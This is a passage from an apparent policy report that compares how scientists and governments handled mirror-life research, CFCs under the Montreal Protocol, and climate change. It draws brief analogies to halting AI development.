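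The scientists worry mainly about the immune system, which depends heavily on molecules fitting together. To produce antibodies, an animal's cells normally cut an invader's proteins into fragments and display them to other immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly pass through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. If it largely failed to respond to mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying until they killed their host. Mirror bacteria would not need the special adaptations that other pathogens use against particular hosts, so the scientists fear that they could infect people, animals and plants alike.

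Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest the mirror forms. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They also doubted that any containment would be good enough, since laboratories have accidents and somebody could later remove safeguards built into the organism.

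In 2024, scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want to do for AI. Berg's committee had asked for a delay until somebody understood the risks better, whereas the 2024 prohibition would stay in place indefinitely if nobody learned more. The scientists wanted funders to refuse such work and research rules to prohibit it, and they suggested considering new laws. They did not want new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

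### What scientific bodies, funders and governments did

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, biologists met at Asilomar again. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They added that scientists' self-restraint was not enough and that governments needed to turn it into lasting policy.

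Institutions mostly responded with statements. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life or told their grantees to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, was disappointed that no major scientific body had yet put a moratorium in place, even for research that would lead directly to mirror life.

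The National Academy of Sciences had responded to the 1973 letter with a committee that recommended a moratorium. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, of which it is now part, responded to mirror life with a workshop, held at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. National Academies workshops by design produce no recommendations. The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), accepting that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and seeing few benefits beyond scientific curiosity. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called on scientists to define clear red lines.

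In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes biological agents more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Federally funded researchers whose work may fall within the definition must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report such work, they can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days to write detailed guidance.

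The policy does not prohibit privately funded work. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new statute, and it only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. The warning about mirror life presumably explains the footnote, but the policy itself carries out a presidential order about a different and much older dispute, over experiments that enhance dangerous pathogens.

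Public pressure had little to do with it either. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, told Zadeh she had expected an outcry when the warning appeared and was shocked that hardly anyone noticed. In Cambridge in 1976, alarmed residents had pushed a government to act while the experts argued. On mirror life, the experts broadly agreed but there was little public demand for action, and officials made a small change to a rule they were already writing.

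### Who disagrees

John Glass, one of the 38 authors, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (*Nature*, quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Glass is well placed to know, but nobody seems to have surveyed the relevant specialists, and people who joined the appeal after a meeting about the danger are not a random sample of biologists.

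The biochemist Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas rejects the group's conclusions. He argues that mirror bacteria would fare badly in a world whose molecules have the opposite handedness, because they would face fierce competition and could not use most of the available food. The group replies that some nutrients have no handedness and are plentiful enough in the environment and inside living bodies. Mirror bacteria would grow slowly, but they would still multiply if hardly anything killed them. Researchers can test parts of this dispute using individual molecules rather than organisms, and Fady's institute has listed such experiments. Its early simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Some of the sugars by which immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already occur in both mirror-image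 forms in nature.

Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that a "doomsday scenario" distracts from measurable biological threats and that people may stop believing specialists who keep raising such alarms. Ellington worries about what else scientists might prevent by imposing a ban 25 years early, and compares it to stopping the transistor because of social media's later effects on young people. The comparison seems weak for a ban on creating the organism itself, since WHO and the 38 authors think chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. It is stronger for a ban on the research that leads up to the organism.

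The agreement does not extend to that research. Some scientists want to stop short of making a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery with which cells make proteins. It could speed up drug discovery, but Glass says it would also bring mirror life closer. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who has worked towards making one for a decade, warned in *Nature* in September 2025 against hasty bans and against letting anxiety obscure how much remains unknown. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

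The dispute resembles the one over halt criteria for AI. People readily agree to ban the final, catastrophic object, but a useful criterion has to apply earlier, to something with legitimate uses, and people who want those uses have a reason to object. At a panel in Geneva, science-policy adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line is easier to agree on, but if it covers only the finished organism, it leaves little time to react. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable warning signs before the first organism exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it.

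### What the scientists gave up

Berg's committee deferred experiments its members could have done that month. Everyone in the field expected the technique to be important, and laboratories that observed the moratorium risked losing credit for discoveries to those that did not. They could accept that risk because the delay was short. The mirror-life scientists gave up a goal that was at least a decade away. Some of them had won grants and planned years of work around it, so giving it up was a real loss. But no company's revenue depends on mirror bacteria, and the scientists did not call for a halt to the promising drug research.

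Scientists give up little by promising not to create mirror life while the hazard is distant, but the promise will become harder to keep. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments had to hold for seven months among a few laboratories, whereas one on mirror life would have to hold for decades, as the work becomes easier and people who never agreed to it enter the field. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may pursue it anyway, because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk or hope to make a weapon.

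Kalra and colleagues nevertheless want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. Oppenheimer and five colleagues proposed something similar for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Truman rejected it. The advice is easier to accept for mirror life because the harm would probably spread to the country that made the organism, so a government gains nothing by making it first. But this argument works only if governments believe the biologists. A government that thought it could control mirror bacteria as a weapon would face the same choice Truman did, which is why Kalra and colleagues put shared risk assessments with China ahead of other measures.

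*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes the emerging scientific consensus on mirror life as a rare chance to prevent a global threat before it exists, as Fermi had wanted to do with the hydrogen bomb. Governments have made little use of that chance so far. At the end of July 2026, Kalra and colleagues were still urging the United States to begin work on legislation and treaties, because both take years.

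In both cases the US government relied mainly on conditions on research funding. Those conditions applied to nearly everyone doing recombinant DNA research in 1976, when the biotechnology industry was still small, and they probably apply to most American biologists who could work on mirror life today. The researchers who paused work on influenza viruses in 2012 also depended on public funders. Companies that develop frontier AI models get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government could not stop them by withholding grants.

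## CFCs and the ozone layer: a treaty signed before the cause was settled

Private companies made and sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), so governments could not end their use by withholding research grants. By the 1980s industry used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam, spray cans and the cleaning of electronics. In September 1987 more than twenty countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs, and in 1990 its members agreed to end both by 2000. Scientists were still arguing about what had opened a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica when diplomats signed the treaty, although people often cite it as the model case of governments acting on scientific consensus.

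### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A small amount of it in the stratosphere, mostly above ten kilometres, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also allows them to survive for decades in the air. Most gases break down or wash out in rain before they get very high, whereas CFCs drift up intact. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. Two reactions follow:

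1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine passes that oxygen atom to a loose one, which makes more ordinary oxygen, and is free again.

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so it can attack another ozone molecule. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, a 1970s magazine article, estimated that each chlorine atom released destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. Some CFCs last more than a century, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

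Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan described how chlorine destroys ozone in 1973 while studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, but they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, realised that CFCs were such a source.

### The ban on spray cans

American shoppers reacted before the federal government did. They soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Johnson Wax, a large maker of spray cans, gave up CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a teaching site of the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Manufacturers fought back, and a senior executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that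 the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

A National Academy of Sciences committee estimated in a September 1976 report that continuing to release CFCs at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the world's ozone, though the loss could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Nobody could check this against measurements because, by the committee's estimate, past emissions had destroyed about 0.5 percent of the ozone, while natural swings could be as large as 5 percent in either direction.

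The committee thought governments would almost certainly have to regulate CFCs at some point, but saw no need to hurry. Waiting two years for better measurements would increase the eventual ozone loss by no more than a sixth of a percentage point, and might cause fewer than five deaths a year a century later.

Federal agencies acted anyway. Within about a month the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFCs in hair sprays and deodorants, and two other agencies soon followed. In 1977 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. This deliberately low standard meant the agency did not have to prove harm. By October 1978 nearly all CFC sprays were illegal in the United States. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while Japan and most of Europe held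 back.

The US government banned the main use of a profitable chemical two years after its own scientific advisers had said that a ban could safely wait. The advisers accepted the mechanism and expected regulation sooner or later, so they disagreed with the agencies only about timing, and the ban did not quite go against expert opinion. The ban also cost little. Inessential sprays such as deodorants accounted for over half of the world's CFC releases, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other propellants, although some of those were flammable. Home refrigerators, which people would have missed much more, accounted for less than 1 percent.

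### Estimates that kept moving

The academy revised its estimate three times over the next eight years, as chemists remeasured the reactions and improved their computer models. Each estimate assumed that emissions would stay roughly constant.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | US policy at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% | Agencies begin to ban CFC sprays |
| 1979 | 16.5% | EPA floats a cap on all CFC production, then lets it lapse |
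| 1982 | 5–9% | No new controls |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Support for a worldwide spray ban, which Europe rejects |

Throughout these revisions, scientists kept the same two basic reactions and revised only their calculations of how much ozone the reactions would destroy in an atmosphere full of other reacting gases. But to officials, a forecast that doubled and then fell by three quarters looked like a poor basis for regulation. When the academy published its highest figure, a British government report expressed doubt that such estimates meant much (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). By 1982 some members of the US delegation to the international talks were saying they would not have banned sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

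In 1983 the United States began to press other countries to ban CFC sprays. It had already banned them at home, so the proposal would have cost it almost nothing. The European Community refused, and the talks stalled. Meanwhile, manufacturers found new uses for CFCs, and in 1984 world production exceeded its level from before the spray bans.

### The hole and the 1986 assessment

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s.

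No model had predicted anything like the Antarctic ozone hole. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick (2005), said that Farman's group had hesitated to publish such a fantastic result, and that the computers processing American and Japanese satellite data had rejected such low readings as anomalies. The British government, which opposed controls on CFCs, then stopped paying for the Antarctic work. The American chemical industry's trade association paid instead, because its members wanted the question answered one way or the other.

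Scientists offered several explanations for the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, and in June 1986 two research groups proposed that clouds in the polar stratosphere might greatly speed up its reactions. Others thought the winds had changed and were carrying air with little ozone up from below, which would mean that CFCs were not the cause.

The assessment that diplomats relied on dealt mostly with the rest of the world. In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization published *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a NASA-led review of nearly 1,100 pages by about 150 scientists from many countries. It replaced the competing national reports that governments had relied on until then. The reviewers concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone, and in the chapter on *Model Predictions* they named two CFCs as the principal threats.

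American industry changed its position soon afterwards. In September 1986 a lobby of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs said it would accept international limits, and DuPont called for a worldwide limit on production. When negotiations resumed that December, the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, according to an NJIT chronology. The European Community would consider only a freeze.

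Over the following months, officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position. Some suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and Congress and the press ridiculed the idea. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong controls. Reagan personally decided in favour of them, although by then his negotiators had fallen back to proposing a 50 percent cut.

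### What scientists agreed on when the treaty was signed

In the treaty's preamble, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the governments recognised that emissions of certain substances "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer in a way likely to harm people and the environment. They called their controls "precautionary measures". They did not state that CFCs had already depleted the ozone layer, and the preamble does not mention Antarctica.

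This wording matched the science fairly closely. Most atmospheric scientists accepted that CFCs released chlorine in the stratosphere, that the chlorine destroyed ozone, and that the losses would become large if emissions kept growing. But Benedick testified that thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the populated middle latitudes. The models did not predict a global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, and the limited measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed, if anything, a decline. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

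That September, an expedition in southern Chile was trying to find the cause of the ozone hole. David Fahey, who took part and later co-chaired the treaty's scientific panel, told Scientific American in *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb* that diplomats signed the treaty "without knowing for sure" what was causing the hole. Benedick's delegation was careful never to exaggerate the scientific case, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against it.

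The ozone hole may still have sped up the negotiations. Sunstein thinks it caught the public's imagination and transformed the politics, which is plausible because people can fear a hole even when its cause is unknown. However, the evidence available in September 1987 did not yet prove that CFCs had caused it.

The experts had therefore agreed that if emissions grew, the world would lose a lot of ozone. The halt criteria for AI imagined in the 2023 forum post take the same if-then form. The ozone scientists, though, could point to reactions that anyone could reproduce in a laboratory, and could estimate how much damage a given quantity of CFCs would do. In April 1987, modellers met at Würzburg, in West Germany, to compare the effects of different controls. AI researchers have no comparable experiments or models for loss of control.

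### How the treaty was built to tighten

The Protocol required industrial countries to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. A freeze on halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, was to follow a few years after the CFC freeze. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

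Since nobody knew whether these cuts were too large or too small, the negotiators included a procedure for changing them. Panels of experts would review the science, technology and economics in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Members could then adjust the cuts, by consensus if possible. If that failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, if it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision would bind even the countries that had voted against it, normally after six months and without a new treaty.

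The negotiators made it harder to cancel the 50 percent cut, which would happen automatically unless a two-thirds majority representing two thirds of consumption voted against it. In effect, once the treaty was in force, the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted to relax it. A country unsure about the science could sign in 1987 knowing that experts would review the science again before the deepest cut, but it could not use continuing uncertainty to delay that cut.

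### What the evidence showed in 1988

The first results from the Antarctic expedition came out about two weeks after the signing. A NASA aircraft had flown into the hole and found that ozone fell where reactive chlorine rose. The explanation is roughly that winter winds circle Antarctica and isolate the air above it, which becomes cold enough for icy clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles, chlorine from harmless compounds turns into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine destroys most of the ozone at that height within weeks.

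In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA with other agencies, reported on whether ozone was declining elsewhere. Its members reanalysed nearly all the existing measurements and found that some earlier satellite estimates of global ozone loss, about 1 percent a year, were much too high because researchers had misjudged how fast an instrument part was wearing out.

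A real loss remained after this correction. Between 1969 and 1986, ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by an annual average of 1.7 to 3 percent, and by 2.3 to 6.2 percent in winter, when the models had predicted no more than about 2 percent. The panel wrote that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica. It was more careful about the rest of the world, writing that the changes there "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. Benedick later recalled that the report had implicated CFCs beyond dispute, which is stronger than what the panel wrote about the global losses.

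In February, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March, writing that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*). Three weeks later, and days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. One of DuPont's own scientists, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel, so the company's managers did not have to rely on outsiders to judge whether the analysis was sound.

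The US Senate had approved the treaty unanimously the day before the panel announced its results. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out for the first time, going further than the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988).

### From a 50 percent cut to a phase-out

The new evidence increased alarm and showed that the treaty's target of halving CFC emissions was too weak. The natural concentration of chlorine over Antarctica was about 0.6 parts per billion, and the hole had appeared only after it passed 2. By the late 1980s it had reached 3 and was rising. Because CFCs last so long, halving emissions would still add chlorine faster than the atmosphere removed it. Even holding the concentration at 3 would leave the hole there permanently. To bring it back below 2, countries would have to stop emitting CFCs almost completely.

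This calculation carried little weight before anyone knew that chlorine caused the hole, because a 50 percent cut was a reasonable compromise when the loss was distant and uncertain.

The treaty's panels met early and reported in 1989. In a summary for the negotiators, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), they listed four major findings made since the signing, beginning with the cause of the Antarctic hole. They also warned that the same chemistry was at work in the Arctic. On 29 June 1990 the members met in London and adopted deeper cuts "on the basis of assessments" by the panels, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Industrial countries would phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and a new fund would help developing countries switch.

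The preamble changed too. The amended text, reprinted in the *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2023), refers to the "scientifically established problem of ozone depletion", a phrase that was not in the 1987 version.

A treaty on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure, with limits that tighten by default and expert reviews at fixed dates. This would suit risks that grow gradually and leave measurable traces. The ozone layer thinned over years, and most of it was still there when scientists confirmed the cause. With loss of control of AI, there might be no such interval between the first firm evidence and irreversible harm. A treaty that waited for its next review would then tighten its limits too late.

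### Four explanations of why governments acted

Scholars still dispute why the negotiations succeeded:

- Peter Haas, a political scientist, credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that its members gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and helped to shape their policies.
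- Edward Parson, in his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives more weight to assessment panels. In his view research alone did not move officials, who could always find a scientist to disagree, but an authoritative joint statement of the evidence could.
- Sunstein argues that the United States acted because its own analysis showed that it would gain far more than it paid.
- Others point to industry. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, stresses that the companies controlled the technology on which any solution depended.

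None of these explanations accounts for every step. The 1978 spray ban fits Parson's explanation poorly, because the most authoritative panel of the day had advised that there was no hurry. Public alarm and the ready supply of other propellants explain the ban better.

The American proposal of December 1986 fits both Haas's and Parson's explanations, since the international assessment had appeared that year and members of the network held relevant posts. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes Benedick at the State Department and Robert Watson at NASA alongside Rowland, Molina and Farman. But several of these scientists had been warning about CFCs since the mid-1970s, and the network had not prevented the deadlock of the early 1980s. Farman's presence in Britain did not persuade the British government either. The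 network seems to have been effective mainly once it had a joint assessment.

Sunstein's evidence is strongest for the spring of 1987, when the White House's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, even using industry's cost estimates. Benedick called the study a major break in the dispute within the administration. But the US had proposed its 95 percent cut several months earlier, so the study can explain why the president did not retreat further, but not why his negotiators had started from so strong a position.

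Sunstein also reproduces EPA's figures for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

If these numbers are even roughly right, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, since it would have gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Truman and his advisers had seen no such gain in giving up the hydrogen bomb alone. The final version of EPA's analysis, its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), is dated August 1988, almost a year after the signing, although officials had seen earlier estimates. Most of the benefit came from preventing some five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The economists could only count those deaths because atmospheric scientists had agreed on a method for projecting the loss of ozone. Sunstein's explanation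 therefore depends on expert agreement more than it appears to. (He also lists the Ozone Trends Panel among the findings that paved the way to Montreal, which cannot be right, since it reported six months later.)

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann rejects Sunstein's account altogether. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he writes that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive role and that an alliance of scientists and officials won despite long resistance from Reagan's White House. He relies on Benedick's book, which is also Sunstein's source for the remark about the economists' study. Grundmann seems right about who started the campaign, but he leaves out that study, which helped the campaign survive.

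Grundmann also calls it a myth that settled science produced the treaty. He argues that Europe agreed to it for political reasons, because the Greens had entered the West German parliament and Britain was outmanoeuvred within the European Community. But the Greens won their first seats in 1983, and the Community was still resisting deep cuts in early 1987, so the Greens' influence must have been slow or indirect.

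### Which came first, substitutes or regulation

The dates only partly support the popular view that DuPont backed limits on CFCs because it had substitutes ready to sell, as Europeans suspected at the time. DuPont had shelved its research on alternatives around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. In June 1986 manufacturers said only that substitutes might be possible if the price was high enough. DuPont continued to dispute the need for deep cuts until March 1988.

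Regulation did much to bring about the substitutes. *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that the prospect of controls had led producers to speed up their work on them. Benedick says the treaty's targets were beyond the best available technology when governments set them. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced it could clean circuit boards with a compound derived from citrus fruit.

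Commercial interests made the companies easier to persuade. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers had already lost their spray market while European rivals kept theirs. If the United States was likely to regulate further, the American producers preferred rules that bound everyone. A worldwide treaty would also create a worldwide market for CFC substitutes. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer that had done the most to strengthen its government's opposition, saw the same opportunity.

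DuPont's reversal is the best evidence that scientific findings had an effect of their own. The company's costs and its prospects for substitutes can hardly have changed in the three weeks between the chairman's refusal and the announcement, but the Ozone Trends Panel had reported in that time. But the treaty already required DuPont's home market to shrink by half, so when the panel's findings changed DuPont's position, the company had much less to lose than in 1974.

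Governments adopted stricter limits on CFCs as the evidence improved. They banned CFC sprays in 1978 based on a laboratory mechanism and a rough forecast, agreed to halve CFCs in 1987 based on a joint assessment of future ozone losses, and agreed to end them in 1990, after scientists had measured the damage and identified its cause. This pattern supports the looser form of the forum argument, in which governments want more agreement before they take more drastic measures. The support is limited because the expected cost of giving up CFCs was falling over the same years, and because the rich countries that used most of them also expected to suffer from the damage. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (Legal Planet, 2019) points out that this second condition is much less true of greenhouse gases.

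## Climate change: strong consensus and continued emissions

Governments agreed to end CFCs sixteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Climate scientists have expected since at least 1979 that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas would warm the earth substantially. They now agree more firmly than ozone scientists did in 1987, yet annual greenhouse gas emissions are about two thirds higher than in 1990. This is strong evidence against the hope that governments will act once experts agree, but not against the forum post's claim.

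### The Charney report

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off, so adding more of it warms the lower atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs still more heat. By the late 1970s several groups had built computer models of this, and the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far to trust them. The Academy convened nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July 1979.

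In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They searched for overlooked processes that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might notice nothing until a large change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

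The group chose a narrow question. It took the rise in carbon dioxide as given and did not estimate how much fuel people would burn, which regions would suffer or what the damage would cost. Temperature records did not yet show a definite trend, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*. Like the ozone scientists, the group agreed on an if-then claim about a harm that nobody could yet measure. Its estimate has held up better than the academy's ozone forecasts, since the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C.

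### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research for governments. Over six rounds of reports, its authors became steadily more certain that people were causing the warming:

| Year | The authors' judgement |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The observed warming could be largely natural |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the recent warming (at least a 66% chance) |
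| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the main cause (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | It is unequivocal that people have warmed the climate |

Experts review IPCC drafts in the first round, experts and governments in the second, and governments alone in the third, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Governments then "accept" the long underlying chapters and discuss only the much shorter summary for policymakers line by line, as the IPCC (2024) explains. A lead author of the IPCC's report on land described in ECO Magazine how delegates from 195 governments at one such session had five days, plus one in reserve, to agree on every word of about 40 pages, while the authors answered their comments. Recent summaries have grown by 17 to 53 percent during government review and approval.

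Critics object that government approval lets the largest polluters edit the IPCC's summaries. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the 2023 summary. The IPCC benefits because governments come to treat the findings as their own, according to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme 2022). An oil exporter that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. Because governments must approve the text, the summaries are probably more cautious than the scientists' own views. The procedure is also slow, with five to eight years between rounds, which would be a serious drawback for anyone copying it for AI.

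### Counting papers

Because governments help to word the IPCC's summaries, other researchers have tried to measure agreement from the scientific literature. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the search terms "global climate change" or "global warming". Of these, 66.4 percent took no position on the cause of the warming. Of those that did, 97.1 percent endorsed the view that people are causing it. When the team asked authors to rate their own papers, the equivalent figure was 97.2 percent.

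In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), the economist Richard Tol complained that the team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for and had not explained how it kept the raters independent. He did not dispute that a consensus exists. Scientists' ratings of their own papers answer part of his criticism.

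Climate sceptics, in a comment reprinted in Ikon London Magazine, put the true figure at 0.3 percent. They counted only abstracts that explicitly attributed more than half of the warming to people, and divided by all 11,944. Few fields would show a consensus by this method, since authors seldom restate what their readers already accept. The sceptics' objection that Cook's team used several definitions of the consensus interchangeably is more convincing. About three quarters of the endorsing abstracts did so only implicitly, and most did not specify how much of the warming was due to people.

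In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) searched for dissenting papers. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. A second search of the whole collection, using keywords that sceptics favour, found 28 sceptical papers. Their figure of over 99 percent counts papers without a stated position as part of the consensus. That is generous, but the figure stays above 99 percent when those papers are excluded.

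Both studies count papers rather than scientists, so prolific authors count for more. They also measure agreement only on whether people are causing the warming. A scientist can accept this and still doubt that the warming will be catastrophic, or oppose a particular carbon tax. Even the best-documented consensus in this report is therefore far from agreement that governments should halt any activity.

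### What governments did

In 1992, when the IPCC still thought the observed warming might be natural, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The treaty set industrial countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

Binding limits were harder to agree on. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any treaty that would limit its emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm its economy. Neither objection was about the science. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed that industrial countries would cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, while developing countries, including China, would have no limits. President Clinton's administration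 signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by letting each country write its own pledge, with no penalty for missing it. Nearly every government joined, agreeing to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 65 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990, according to European Union data reported by EU Reporter. They rose another 0.7 percent in 2025, to a record 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other gases to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect), according to Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026). These figures exclude land-use changes such as deforestation.

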